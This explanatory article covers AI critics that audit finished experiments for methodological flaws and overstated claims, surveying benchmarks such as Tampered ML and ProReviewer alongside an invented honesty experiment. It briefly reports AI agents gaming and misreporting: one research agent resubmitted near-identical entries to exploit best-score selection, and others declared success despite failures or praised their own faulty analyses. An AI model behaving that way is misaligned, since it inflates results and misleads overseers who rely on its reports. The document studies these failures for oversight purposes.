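# AI critics that review completed experiments for flawed methods and overstated conclusions

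## What a post-hoc critic is

A post-hoc critic is an AI model that examines an experiment after another model or a person has finished it, and lists its flaws. The model that designed, ran and wrote up the experiment is called the author agent. The critic receives the written report and sometimes also the plan, code, data and logs (automatic records of what the author agent's programs did). Each criticism it returns, called a flag, addresses one specific point. A usable flag includes evidence, such as a line of code or a number in a table, and a severity, which is how much the problem damages the conclusion. Review is called reading-only if the critic works from the written report alone, and execution-grounded if it also runs code, repeats analyses or recomputes numbers.

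Critics look for methodological flaws and overstated conclusions. A methodological flaw is a choice in design, measurement or analysis that stops the result from supporting the claim. Often the choice introduces a confound, which is a second factor that changed along with the one under test and could explain the result. An overstated conclusion is a claim that is stronger, broader or more causal than the evidence allows. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a sound experiment can have an abstract that exaggerates its findings.

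*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a working system in which a coding agent that runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models picks a research question, carries out the study and writes a paper. A reviewer that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, a model from a different company, then gets the draft and its records. The reviewer notes what result it would expect from the title and question alone, reruns the study through a script that regenerates the reported numbers, checks that the plans are older than the results, and searches for prior work. Its review contains a verdict, six scores and numbered findings, and the author agent has two hours to respond. Across five runs, the reviewer recomputed the results in every first draft. The problems it found were in how the drafts interpreted their results, which rerunning code can't check, and the author agent then fixed them.

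Severity matters because a long list of concerns can obscure a fatal one. In two case studies of agent-run AI research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compared reviews by the agents' own subagents with reviews by human experts. The subagents raised the issues that the experts considered most damning, such as the use of hand-curated and synthetic examples. But they also raised many minor concerns, and the author agent gave all of them similar weight.

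### Neighbouring kinds of review

Feedback during an experiment can still change what the agent runs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an add-on for the coding agent Codex that triggers one check after the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out and another before it ends its response. A post-hoc critic reviews the experiment too late to prevent mistakes, but it can see the completed work, including which of several runs the author agent chose to report and what that agent concluded from them.

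Reviewers of proposals work at the other end, before any results exist. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, show a model two versions of an experiment proposal, one of which contains an inserted flaw, and ask which is sounder. The skill overlaps with a post-hoc critic's, but a proposal has no conclusion to overstate and no code that might depart from the plan. (Fujimura's system has a stage like this too. Confusingly, the model that Fujimura calls the "critic" comments only on candidate questions, before the study starts.)

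Automatic grading needs an answer key, which a critic of new research doesn't have. Nobody knows what the result should be, so the critic has to argue from how it was produced. The two roles can overlap, as in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026), where a Judge agent examines attempts to reproduce target figures. The Judge does a critic's work when it traces plotted values back to the saved data and code, and records each issue with its evidence as critical or non-critical (a misplaced legend is non-critical). It also grades, comparing the results with prescribed checkpoints and using evaluation criteria that the other agents never see.

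In self-review, the model that did the work also judges it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an author agent that ran a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a study of a given size is to detect a real effect. The agent's code counted a factor of six twice, which raised the reported power to 23%, where the standard formula gives roughly 8 to 14%. The self-review praised this analysis as the strongest contribution of the agent's paper and named as the weakest point something the paper had already hedged. This single case was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. But it suggests why designers give the review to a second model, preferably one from a different family, since a fresh copy of the same model may repeat the same mistake.

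### An invented example

The experiment below is invented, but agents now do similar work. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, and measured the effect on safety benchmarks.

Suppose an author agent reports that a new training method makes language models more honest. It measures honesty as the share of 500 test questions on which a model admits that it does not know the answer instead of making one up. A model trained the standard way scores 71%, and a model trained with the new method scores 76%. The code and logs add some details:

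- The author agent tried twenty settings of the new method on a separate validation set and kept the best. It ran the standard method once, with default settings.
- It trained each model with a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.
- It saved ten checkpoints of the new model (snapshots taken during training), scored all ten on the test questions and reported the highest. For the standard method it used the last checkpoint.

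A good critique of the tuning cites the two configuration files and explains that the method and the amount of tuning changed together. Tuning is therefore a confound, because twenty tries at the standard method might also have closed the gap. Ebadian and colleagues call extra tuning for one side an "unfair comparison". The remedy is to give the standard method the same twenty tries. A poor critique would state that the baseline "could be stronger", which is true of almost any paper and doesn't tell the author agent what to change.

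The critic should be more cautious about the single seed. Two runs of the same method with different seeds might differ by one point or by six, and this experiment did not measure that spread. The critic should point this out, but it should not claim that the five-point gain is noise, because the gain could also be real. Running several seeds per method and reporting the spread would help settle the question.

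Picking the checkpoint on the test set is a form of data leakage, because information that should have been kept from the method has shaped the result. A critic can estimate how much this inflates the score. Suppose all ten checkpoints had a true honesty rate of 73%. A score on 500 questions then has a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27 / 500), or about two percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the reported figure would be about three points too high. The inflation is probably smaller than that, because the ten checkpoints resemble one another and answer the same questions, which makes their errors partly correlated. Still, it helps only the new method, and the whole gap is five points. The author agent should choose the checkpoint on the validation set and then score it once, ideally on fresh test questions.

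The conclusion, "Makes language models more honest", is a causal claim about models and honesty in general. The evidence shows only that one tuned run, at a checkpoint picked on the test questions, scored five points above one untuned run on a single test. A good critic proposes wording like that and adds which repairs would justify a stronger claim. It also ranks its flags by severity. The tuning, the seed and the choice of checkpoint are all serious because each could produce the gap without any gain in honesty. The author agent can fix the wording without a new experiment, but only by claiming less.

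How much of this a critic could find depends on what it receives. If the report never mentions the ten checkpoints, a critic that can only read the report can at best ask how the author agent chose the checkpoint it reported.

### Detection rate, false alarms and precision

A critic of the honesty experiment might raise five flags but miss the overstated conclusion. Three flags correctly identify the tuning, the single seed and the checkpoint choice. The fourth, also correct, is about an unlabelled chart axis. The fifth is that test questions slipped into the training data, but the logs show that the author agent removed every overlap.

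The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of known errors that a reviewer reports. If the known errors are the three flaws and the overstated conclusion, the critic found three out of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that are correct. Here it is four out of five, or 80%, because the flag about leaked test questions is a false alarm, a report of a problem that does not exist. A stricter scorer who gave no credit for the unlabelled axis would get 60%, so precision figures from different studies may not be comparable.

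Neither detection rate nor precision is very informative alone. A critic that objected to every sentence would have a perfect detection rate and be useless. Precision also depends on the work under review, because every flag on a flawless experiment is a false alarm, however good the critic is. Measuring a detection rate requires a list of the errors actually present, and ordinary experiments don't come with one. Researchers therefore often use planted errors, which they insert into a paper or design so that they know what a reviewer should find.

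### Origins

The idea of training models to criticise other models' work comes from research on how people can supervise AI systems whose output they struggle to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in short summaries. They worried that a model trained on human approval might learn to produce wrong answers that look good to a careless evaluator. They hoped critiques would help, because checking a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. False alarms were a problem from the start, because the setup forced the model to write a critique even of a perfect answer. Separate scores estimated whether the answer had any flaw and whether the critique was valid. The task was much easier than auditing an experiment. A person needs about ten minutes to evaluate one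 of these summaries, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

Tests on research papers followed in 2023, when *ReviewerGPT?* gave GPT-4 thirteen short papers, each with a planted error. The model found seven of the errors. Asking it a specific question, such as whether the paper contained an error, worked better than asking for a review. *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's comments on thousands of human-written papers with those of the human reviewers. This comparison measures whether a model raises the points a person would raise, but not whether those points are right.

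OpenAI returned to the subject in June 2024 with CriticGPT, a critic of computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The trained critic attached each comment to a quoted passage of the code, much as a flag attaches to one point of an experiment. Contractors rated whether the critiques caught the planted bug and whether they contained nitpicks or invented problems. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues compared this to the trade-off between precision and recall. The code snippets were short, and the task did not involve judging what an experiment had shown.

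Two months later, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automated reviewer as part of a system that did its own research. The system generated ideas, ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers for less than $15 each. The reviewer, based on GPT-4o, took the text of the finished paper and returned scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision to accept or reject. The developers tested it against the decisions on 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. This measured agreement about overall quality, so a reviewer could do well without finding any specific flaw.

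### Why the need grew

Once agents produced whole studies, there might be no person who had run the experiment and knew where it was weak. One paper from a later version of the AI Scientist scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the journal account of the system, calls automatic evaluation of the system's output at scale a central challenge. It lists faulty implementations and a lack of deep methodological rigour among the system's common failures.

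The volume of submissions makes this worse. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes the experience of Arcadia Impact, which runs automated research on AI alignment. Four to six agents work for about sixteen hours and hand in a couple of hundred submissions, in language that gets steadily harder to understand. After one run, the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. Closer analysis showed that the researcher had missed one agent using the checkpoint trick from the honesty example. The agent had decided the score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row, because only its best score would count.

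Post-hoc review is now also a product feature. Biomni, Phylo's AI agent for biomedical research, has a Scientific Review function that sends a completed response to a separate reviewer agent. According to the documentation, last updated on 31 October 2026, the reviewer looks for scientific errors, unsupported claims, misused data, missing limitations and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Users cannot start a review while the first agent is still working. Reviews can start automatically, but this setting is experimental and off by default. Phylo suggests asking afterwards which findings change the conclusion and which affect only presentation, which leaves users to do some of the sorting by severity. It advises them to treat the result as "a critique, not a certification". For clinical, safety-critical or publication-ready work, it tells them to inspect the data, reproduce the key calculations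 independently and have a qualified person review the conclusions. The documentation gives no detection rate or precision for the feature.

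## Recognising a methodological flaw

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) divides a paper into four parts. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions add up to a finding, which is the contribution the paper claims. A finding is sound only if all its conclusions are sound and together support it. Likewise, a conclusion is sound only if all its results are sound and together support it. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

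A methodological flaw is a problem in how an experiment was designed or run that keeps its result from supporting the conclusion, even if the result is accurate. In the honesty experiment, the new model's score was calculated correctly, but the extra tuning alone could have produced it, without the new method. A critic can therefore check any result by asking whether it could have been the same if the claim were false.

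Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, use a similar test for experiment proposals, judging whether the design can rigorously test the given hypothesis. Their definition of soundness excludes novelty, importance and whether the hypothesis turns out to be true. A sound experiment can still reach a wrong answer through bad luck.

Whether a choice counts as a flaw depends on the claim. Training with a single seed is a flaw if the author agent concludes that the method makes models more honest, but not if it concludes only that one run scored higher than another.

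### Slips, bugs, limitations and defensible choices

An arithmetic error doesn't affect the experiment's design. If the author agent writes that 380 out of 500 is 67%, correcting the figure fixes the report. A code bug makes the program depart from the design, as when a scoring script counts an empty answer as an admission of ignorance. The agent has to fix the script and rerun it, but it doesn't need a new design. However, a bug can do the same damage as a methodological flaw. A script that accidentally copies test questions into the training data causes leakage even if the plan kept them separate.

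A disclosed limitation is harmless if the claim stays within it. For example, an author agent can report one seed per method if it claims only that this run scored higher. Disclosing a flaw doesn't fix it if the claim stays the same. If the agent used the test questions to pick its checkpoint, its score is still inflated even when it admits this in an appendix.

Flaws are hardest to distinguish from defensible choices that the critic would have made differently. Every experiment involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether to drop incomplete responses or count them as wrong. Disagreeing with such a choice is a matter of preference, but the choice becomes a flaw if the agent tried several options and reported only the one that favoured its method. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* that the strong incentive to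 report a record score often leads researchers into bad practices that fall short of fraud. Some of these practices are hard to spot because each choice looks reasonable on its own.

### Eight kinds of flaw

Ebadian and colleagues sort the flaws in their benchmark, *Tampered ML*, into eight kinds. Most are easy to picture as changes to the honesty experiment:

- Confounded comparison: the design contains a confound. For example, the new method's training data might also come from a newer and cleaner collection.
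- Blocked mechanism: the set-up removes the situation in which the method could help. A method that teaches models to admit ignorance can't show its value on questions that both models can answer.
- Measurement mismatch: the metric or baseline doesn't fit the claim, even if the agent computes everything correctly. Counting how often a model writes "I'm not sure" measures hedging, and a model can hedge about things it knows.
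- Unfair comparison: one side gets an advantage, such as a stronger prompt. The new model might receive a reminder that it may decline to answer, while the standard model gets the bare question.
- Degenerate comparison: the conditions leave no room for a meaningful difference. If the prompt pushes both models to decline every question, both score 100%, whatever their training did.
- Unmet theoretical prerequisite: the analysis relies on a theorem or formal assumption whose conditions the experiment doesn't meet. The standard error of two points for the honesty score assumes 500 independent questions. If the test really has 50 questions in ten paraphrases each, and a model always treats the paraphrases alike, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 50), or about six points.
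- Circular evaluation: the evaluation assumes what it is supposed to test. If the newly trained model also judges which answers are honest, the scores partly measure how far each model agrees with the new one.
- Data leakage: the leaked information can be test questions, but also validation labels or data from the future. In gesture recognition, for instance, the same people may appear in the training and test sets, so a high score may not carry over to strangers.

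Some flaws are of more than one kind. The uneven tuning in the honesty experiment, for example, is both an unfair comparison and a confound. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the benchmark and data leakage only 2.8%, but these shares depend on which flaws a language model planted, not on how often researchers make each mistake. Leakage is common in practice. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan found it in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

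### Building the test pairs

Ebadian and colleagues started from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. For each pair, a language model took one central experiment from a paper and listed its set-up, data, tuning, metrics and controls. To avoid inventing details, it marked anything the paper didn't state as unspecified. It then turned the list into a proposal.

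To make the flawed version, a model used the list of facts to plan a flaw, then edited the proposal to include it. Planning first helps ensure that the edit changes the method and not just the wording. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit alters 2% of the text, or roughly twenty words.

Further automatic checks rejected a pair if the altered detail matched another experiment in the same paper, or if a single experiment could satisfy both descriptions. They also rejected pairs in which a reader would need the original paper to see the flaw, or in which odd phrasing revealed which version was altered. Finally, the researchers removed pairs that a panel of models solved, which left 1,858. Models therefore probably score lower on the benchmark than they would on all the valid pairs.

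The original design doesn't have to be perfect. It may have weaknesses, but the altered version shares them and has one more.

### How often models choose the sounder design

The model under test judges each pair twice, with the order of the designs swapped the second time, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs (½ × ½).

Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 77.9%. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, scored 79.6% on the 1,714 pairs it answered, but it refused the rest in at least one order. Counting those refusals as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. Longer reasoning improved the scores of models that supported it, with diminishing returns. But it didn't make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 on its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most of the other models on their highest.

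The order of the designs strongly affected some models' verdicts. Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of single presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Swapping the designs changed its verdict on 871 of the 1,858 pairs (47%). When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the one with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed text first distorts how the model judges the original.

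A post-hoc critic has no sound version to compare with, so a second test, in which models rated each design separately, is closer to its situation. The models rated the designs from 1,000 of the pairs three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. A pair counted as correct if the original had the higher average and as half correct if the averages tied, so chance is 50%. Opus 5 was again the best, at 68.8%. These scores should be compared with accuracy on single presentations, where chance is also 50% and the strongest models score 86–88%. Every model did worse when rating designs separately, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

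This lower figure measures whether a flaw reduced the score, so it isn't a detection rate either. A model could mention the flaw in its explanation and still give both designs an 80.

### Noticing a flaw and giving it due weight

A model that always preferred the first design would be right in one of the two orders for every pair without recognising any flaws. Ebadian and colleagues checked whether this kind of luck explained the inconsistent verdicts. They collected the 8,781 cases in which one of nineteen models was right in exactly one order, and had Opus 4.7 compare the model's reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning identified the altered element, how it had changed and why the change was harmful. For Opus 4.6, the figure was 92%. Only eight cases had reasoning that mentioned no methodological flaw.

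So the models had usually noticed the flaw, but still chose the flawed design when the order changed. In one example, a model wrote that leaving certain failures out of a win rate "raises a red flag". When the two designs were swapped, it praised the same exclusion for isolating the interaction under study. Besides noticing what is wrong and why, a critic has to give the flaw due weight, which means letting it decide the verdict when it invalidates the claim.

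The reasoning models give for wrong choices suggests that detail and common practice can outweigh a flaw. In one case, a model acknowledged that the captions in an altered design leaked some supervision, but preferred that design because the text disclosed the leak, while the original left the procedure unspecified. In another, a model credited a design for following the usual approach in visual reinforcement learning, although a widespread method can still be wrong for a particular claim.

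Models also repeat the justification given for a flawed design. Suppose a proposal limits a rival classifier to the size of the new system's small final stage, in the name of fairness. This puts the rival at a serious disadvantage, because the new system also has earlier stages that do much of the processing. Some errors had other causes, such as applying a sound principle in the wrong direction, criticising both designs without working out which problem was fatal, or relying on a false memory of the published paper.

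Models correct many of these errors when told that a flaw exists. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 harder pairs, which at least one of three strong models had got wrong. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved when told that one design contained a planted flaw and asked which one. Naming the kind of flaw gave the largest further gain. Supplying separate reviews of each design, with the concerns sorted into critical, notable and minor, also helped, even without any hint of tampering. A critic of new research could use only the sorted reviews, because nobody would know beforehand whether the research had a flaw.

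A general instruction to be suspicious can make models reject more work without making them better at recognising flaws. Ho and colleagues extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used the human reviewers' soundness scores as labels. Twelve models then rated each proposal as high or low in soundness. With a neutral prompt, they approved on average 74% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. When instructed to assume low soundness unless the design was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the weak proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones. The gap between the two approval rates, a rough measure of how well the models tell good from bad, went from 18 percentage points to 16.

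The models varied widely around these averages. With the neutral prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 98% of the weak proposals and GPT-5.4 about 35%. The newest Claude model tested was Opus 4.6. The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had read full papers and may have objected to something a proposal would not show. Machine-learning experts therefore judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those the experts considered unsound.

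Models can catch glaring methodological flaws. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But models still approve proposals with subtler flaws, sometimes after pointing those flaws out. One proposal promised a more efficient speech system but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 called the omission important because efficiency was part of the claim, yet still rated the proposal highly. Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover the measurements implicitly. The researchers suspect that familiar benchmarks and baselines outweigh such gaps, though they base this on a few examples and call it a hypothesis.

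For a critic, the same failure would show up in its severity ratings. It could correctly describe a paper's fatal flaw in its seventh flag, but mark it as minor and recommend the paper.

### Where a flaw becomes a matter of judgement

Scores on *Tampered ML* mean little unless the planted flaws are real. Ebadian and colleagues had 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning check 210 pairs, one person per pair. For each pair, the reviewer first chose the better design without knowing which was the original, then saw the flaw and ruled the pair valid, ambiguous or invalid. Reviewers ruled 166 pairs (79%) valid. The sample over-represented pairs that strong models had failed, and reweighting it to match the benchmark gives an estimate of 86% valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 91%.

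Disputed pairs are more common among those that models fail. Reviewers accepted 66% of the pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had all failed, and 93% of those that at least two of them had solved. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore probably reasonable disagreements. If 14% of the benchmark has no clear answer, and Opus 5 lost credit on all of it, those pairs would account for 14 of the 22 points it lost. They probably account for less, because a model will agree with the label on some disputed pairs.

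People also found flaws easier to accept once explained than to spot. Before the reveal, reviewers preferred the original design in only 59% of pairs. They preferred the altered design in 73 pairs, and in 46 of these they later accepted the flaw as valid. This isn't a fair measure of human skill, because the sample favoured difficult pairs and the first step was mainly meant to get reviewers to engage with the designs. Some reviewers may also have deferred to the explanation. But all 17 invalid verdicts came from reviewers who had preferred the altered design or could not decide, and none from those who had preferred the original.

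In most of the 44 pairs that reviewers did not accept, they agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. One wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported." Other reviewers thought the change too small to matter, doubted that the supposed harm would occur, or needed a detail that the proposal left out.

In such cases a critic should state the assumption its objection depends on. Suppose the author agent in the honesty experiment drops every question that a model leaves blank. This is harmless if both models leave the same few questions blank, but serious if the new model leaves many more. The critic can ask for both models' scores with and without the blank questions. If the five-point gap appears either way, dropping them doesn't affect the conclusion.

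### Proposals and finished experiments

Both benchmarks test proposals, so neither measures how well a model reviews completed work. Ebadian and colleagues regard the accuracies they report as optimistic estimates of how models would perform in real oversight. Each pair contains one planted flaw, and comparing the two versions can help a model find it. A real experiment may have several weaknesses that interact. The automatic checks were also meant to ensure that a reader could find the flaw in the text, but an author agent's report may omit the detail needed to find it, such as the ten checkpoints in the honesty experiment. The scores therefore probably overstate how well a critic that reads only the report would do, even though the difficulty filter lowers them.

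Completed experiments offer some clues that proposals can't. According to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, leakage often appears as unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves or a classifier that hardly ever confuses classes. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) treats such patterns as strong warning signs but not proof, since an easy task could also produce them. A critic with access to the data can settle the question by checking whether the same people or questions appear in both the training and test sets.

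## Recognising overstated conclusions and missing limitations

According to *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), conclusions that go beyond the evidence are rarely false outright. A critic compares a claim with the evidence in the report, so it can rightly object to one that later turns out to be true.

James and colleagues score overstatement from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). In one demonstration, they used a model they had trained for the task to score differently worded claims about the same evidence. The evidence came from a study that observed that embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent sentences, moved towards the origin during training. A cautious sentence beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. A sentence that called the movement "consistent" and added an effect the study had not measured scored 0.6. A claim to have formally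 proved that embeddings converge at the origin scored 0.85, because the study contained measurements and plots but no proof.

### Four kinds of overstatement

Overstated strength means claiming more certainty, or a larger effect, than the evidence supports. An author agent might call a difference significant when it was not significant in the statistical test, or present an average result as if it held in every case. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes an AI-written paper that stated "F1 does not improve" (F1 measures how well a classifier works), although F1 did improve in one setting in the paper's own table.

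A conclusion overstates generality when it covers cases that nobody tested. Another paper in the same audit opened its abstract with a claim about "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only logistic regression. This is common in academic work too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of the conclusions in a sample of AI evaluation papers were about "AI" as a class, though a study can test only particular models.

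A conclusion is overstated if it claims that one thing causes another when the evidence shows only a correlation. Suppose an author agent compares thirty existing models and finds that those with more refusals in their training data are more honest. It can't conclude that the refusals caused the honesty, because those models may also be newer or larger. Experiments have the same problem when they are confounded, meaning that something else varies along with the factor being tested.

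Silence about failed or selected runs is harder to spot, because every sentence in the report may be accurate. In the honesty experiment, the new model did score 76% at the reported checkpoint, but the report overstates the result by leaving out the nine other checkpoints. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI research systems for hidden methodological failures. With the manuscript alone, the audit was 53.7% accurate, which is barely better than guessing because the set of cases was balanced. With records of the work, it was 81.5% accurate.

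Whether a conclusion is overstated is a separate question from whether the experiment is sound. Suppose the author agent repeats the honesty experiment properly, with equal tuning, five seeds per method and fresh test questions, and the new method wins by five points every time. The experiment is sound, but "stops language models from making things up" would still be overstated, since the new model makes up an answer to 24% of the questions. Suppose instead that the agent keeps the original experiment and writes that one tuned run beat one untuned run, and that the tuning may explain the gap. That conclusion is modest and accurate, although the experiment is still a poor test of the method.

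### Checking one claim at a time

A critic starts by extracting the claims. *FactReview* (2026), a system for checking papers, instructs its model to split statements whose parts need different evidence, merge repeated claims and preserve the conditions that limit each claim. Suppose the honesty paper's abstract contains the sentence "Our method makes models more honest without making them less useful." This is two claims, because a test of honesty can't show that a model is still useful. The critic should also look for claims implied by the title and figures. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) distinguishes the literal claim in a sentence from the stronger or broader one that a title or figure can suggest.

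Next, the critic looks for the evidence behind each claim. It finds honesty scores of 76% and 71% but no results for usefulness, because the author agent never measured it. The claim about usefulness is therefore unsupported, even if it sounds plausible.

The critic then looks for other explanations of the evidence. Apart from the tuning and the choice of checkpoint, one possibility is that the new training simply taught the model to decline more often, even on questions it can answer. The author agent could check this by giving both models questions they can answer and counting the refusals.

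Finally, the critic proposes the strongest wording that the evidence allows. Here, it would limit the claim to one run of each method, replace "more honest" with "admitted ignorance more often", and drop the claim about usefulness until somebody tests it. For a causal claim that rests on a correlation, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* suggests claiming a predictive association instead.

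How far a claim exceeds its evidence is partly a matter of opinion, and models agree only moderately with James and colleagues' reference scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best models without special training reached 0.49, and a small model trained for the task reached 0.58. Eight other models produced the reference scores, drawing in part on human reviewers' comments, so these figures partly measure agreement between models.

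### Whether automatic reviewers react to faulty reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych tested whether automatic reviewers notice when a paper's claims no longer follow from its evidence. They took 133 accepted, human-written papers from AI conferences and had GPT-4o-mini make up to three altered versions of each:

- In one version, the main finding no longer matched the conclusions behind it. A correlation became a cause, a causal claim changed direction, or a condition disappeared.
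- Another version added an unsupported result to a conclusion. A paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy now also mentioned "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- The last weakened or negated a result that a conclusion depended on, for instance by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

For comparison, the researchers also made harmless edits, such as switching to British spelling or moving the tables to the end. They compared the review of each edited paper with the review of the original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score. None of the reviewers reacted significantly more to the faulty reasoning than to the harmless edits on any of the three measures. The reviewers included three specialised review systems and ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Phi-4.

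The measures could have missed a real reaction, so the researchers also simulated a reviewer that always caught the error. They paraphrased the review of the original paper, added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. This produced a significant difference on all three measures. The check somewhat overstates how sensitive the measures are, because a paraphrase varies less than a freshly written review. The measures are also averages, so a reviewer could have caught a few errors without producing a significant change.

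In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) directly counted the errors that reviews identified. They used three versions of each of 115 of the same papers, with one error in each version. A judge model decided whether any weakness listed in the review identified the error. Their reviewer, ProReviewer, reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, which it marks as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Each criticism in the final review must cite entries in this log.

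ProReviewer had the highest detection rate, at 27%. The reviewer from a later version of the AI Scientist came second with 21%, even though it ran on Qwen3.5-397B, a model about fifty times the size of ProReviewer's Qwen3-8B. The difference was largest for errors in the main finding, a group that includes exaggerated claims. ProReviewer caught 24% of the errors in this group, and the AI Scientist's reviewer caught 9%. The test did not count false alarms, so precision cannot be calculated from it.

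The log also shows which errors the agent noticed but left out of its review. Fang and colleagues examined 50 missed errors of each type. In 44% of the missed errors in conclusions, the agent had logged the inconsistency but gave priority to other weaknesses in its review. In one case, it had marked a claim as weak for overstating the results, but then criticised only missing baselines and limited ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). ProReviewer reported 27% of the errors in conclusions, so by this estimate it had noticed about 59% of them (0.27 + 0.44 × 0.73). Choosing better which errors to report could therefore double the detection rate for these errors without any further reading.

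The agent failed to notice other errors. In about half of the missed errors in results, it did not compare the altered number with the relevant table or figure. Reversed causal claims were the hardest to catch, accounting for 12 of the 50 missed errors in findings. The agent touched on only three of those 12, and only vaguely. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible, so the agent has to work out from the design which one the experiment tested. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) similarly found that earlier models had the most trouble detecting exaggeration when direct causal claims were involved.

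Neither study tested the strongest models now available, such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6-astra, which may do considerably better.

### Overreach in papers written by agents

Agents that write papers also need this kind of check. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a complete machine-learning paper, and lists "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures" among the recurring problems. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* studied 800 runs by research agents and concluded that agents lack the ability to check what they produced against what they found.

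The rate of overclaiming is harder to estimate. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports "claim drift" of 3.6–16.7% for its own research system, depending on the task and the type of check, but these figures include claims that the auditors could not verify as well as confirmed mismatches.

Nguyen and Bagci had two people check five AI-written papers by hand. Only one of the 618 numbers was wrong. Overstatement was more common: five of the 179 claims were overstated, and the raters disagreed about a sixth. Two of the papers came from ScientistCrew, a team of 30 agents that check one another's work, and the other three came from a single agent. On the two tasks both systems attempted, they made the same number of errors per paper.

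One of ScientistCrew's agents, a claim auditor, compares each sentence with a list of claims that the data support. In a separate test, it caught all six planted overstatements in each of three runs, but only three of the five unplanted ones that people had found. In one miss, it matched a sentence about linear classifiers to a listed claim about logistic regression and accepted the broader wording. It flagged the sentence when it read the same paper without the list.

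Nguyen and Bagci then had the auditor first list what the study did not test. It had to examine every sentence that used a term from that list or a universal word such as "all". This version caught four of the five overstatements and flagged 21 of the 173 sentences that people had accepted, down from 24. Its precision was therefore 16% (4 of 25 flags). They designed the new rules after seeing the auditor's earlier errors, so the improvement may be smaller on other papers.

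### Finding the limitations that matter

A limitation is missing if it would change how a reader interprets the result and the report doesn't mention it. No study tests everything, so a critic has to tell which omissions matter. Under the labelling instructions in *PaperCritic* (2026), missing baselines matter when they weaken a claim about performance, and missing datasets matter when they weaken a claim about generality. If the honesty experiment used only English questions, that seriously limits a claim about honesty in any language but hardly affects a claim about one English test.

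In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find limitations in human-written papers. They had GPT-4o introduce a major limitation into language-processing papers, for example by removing important baselines or datasets, and people checked the resulting 1,000 examples. Each model was told which aspect of the paper to examine, such as the experimental design, and was allowed to name three limitations.

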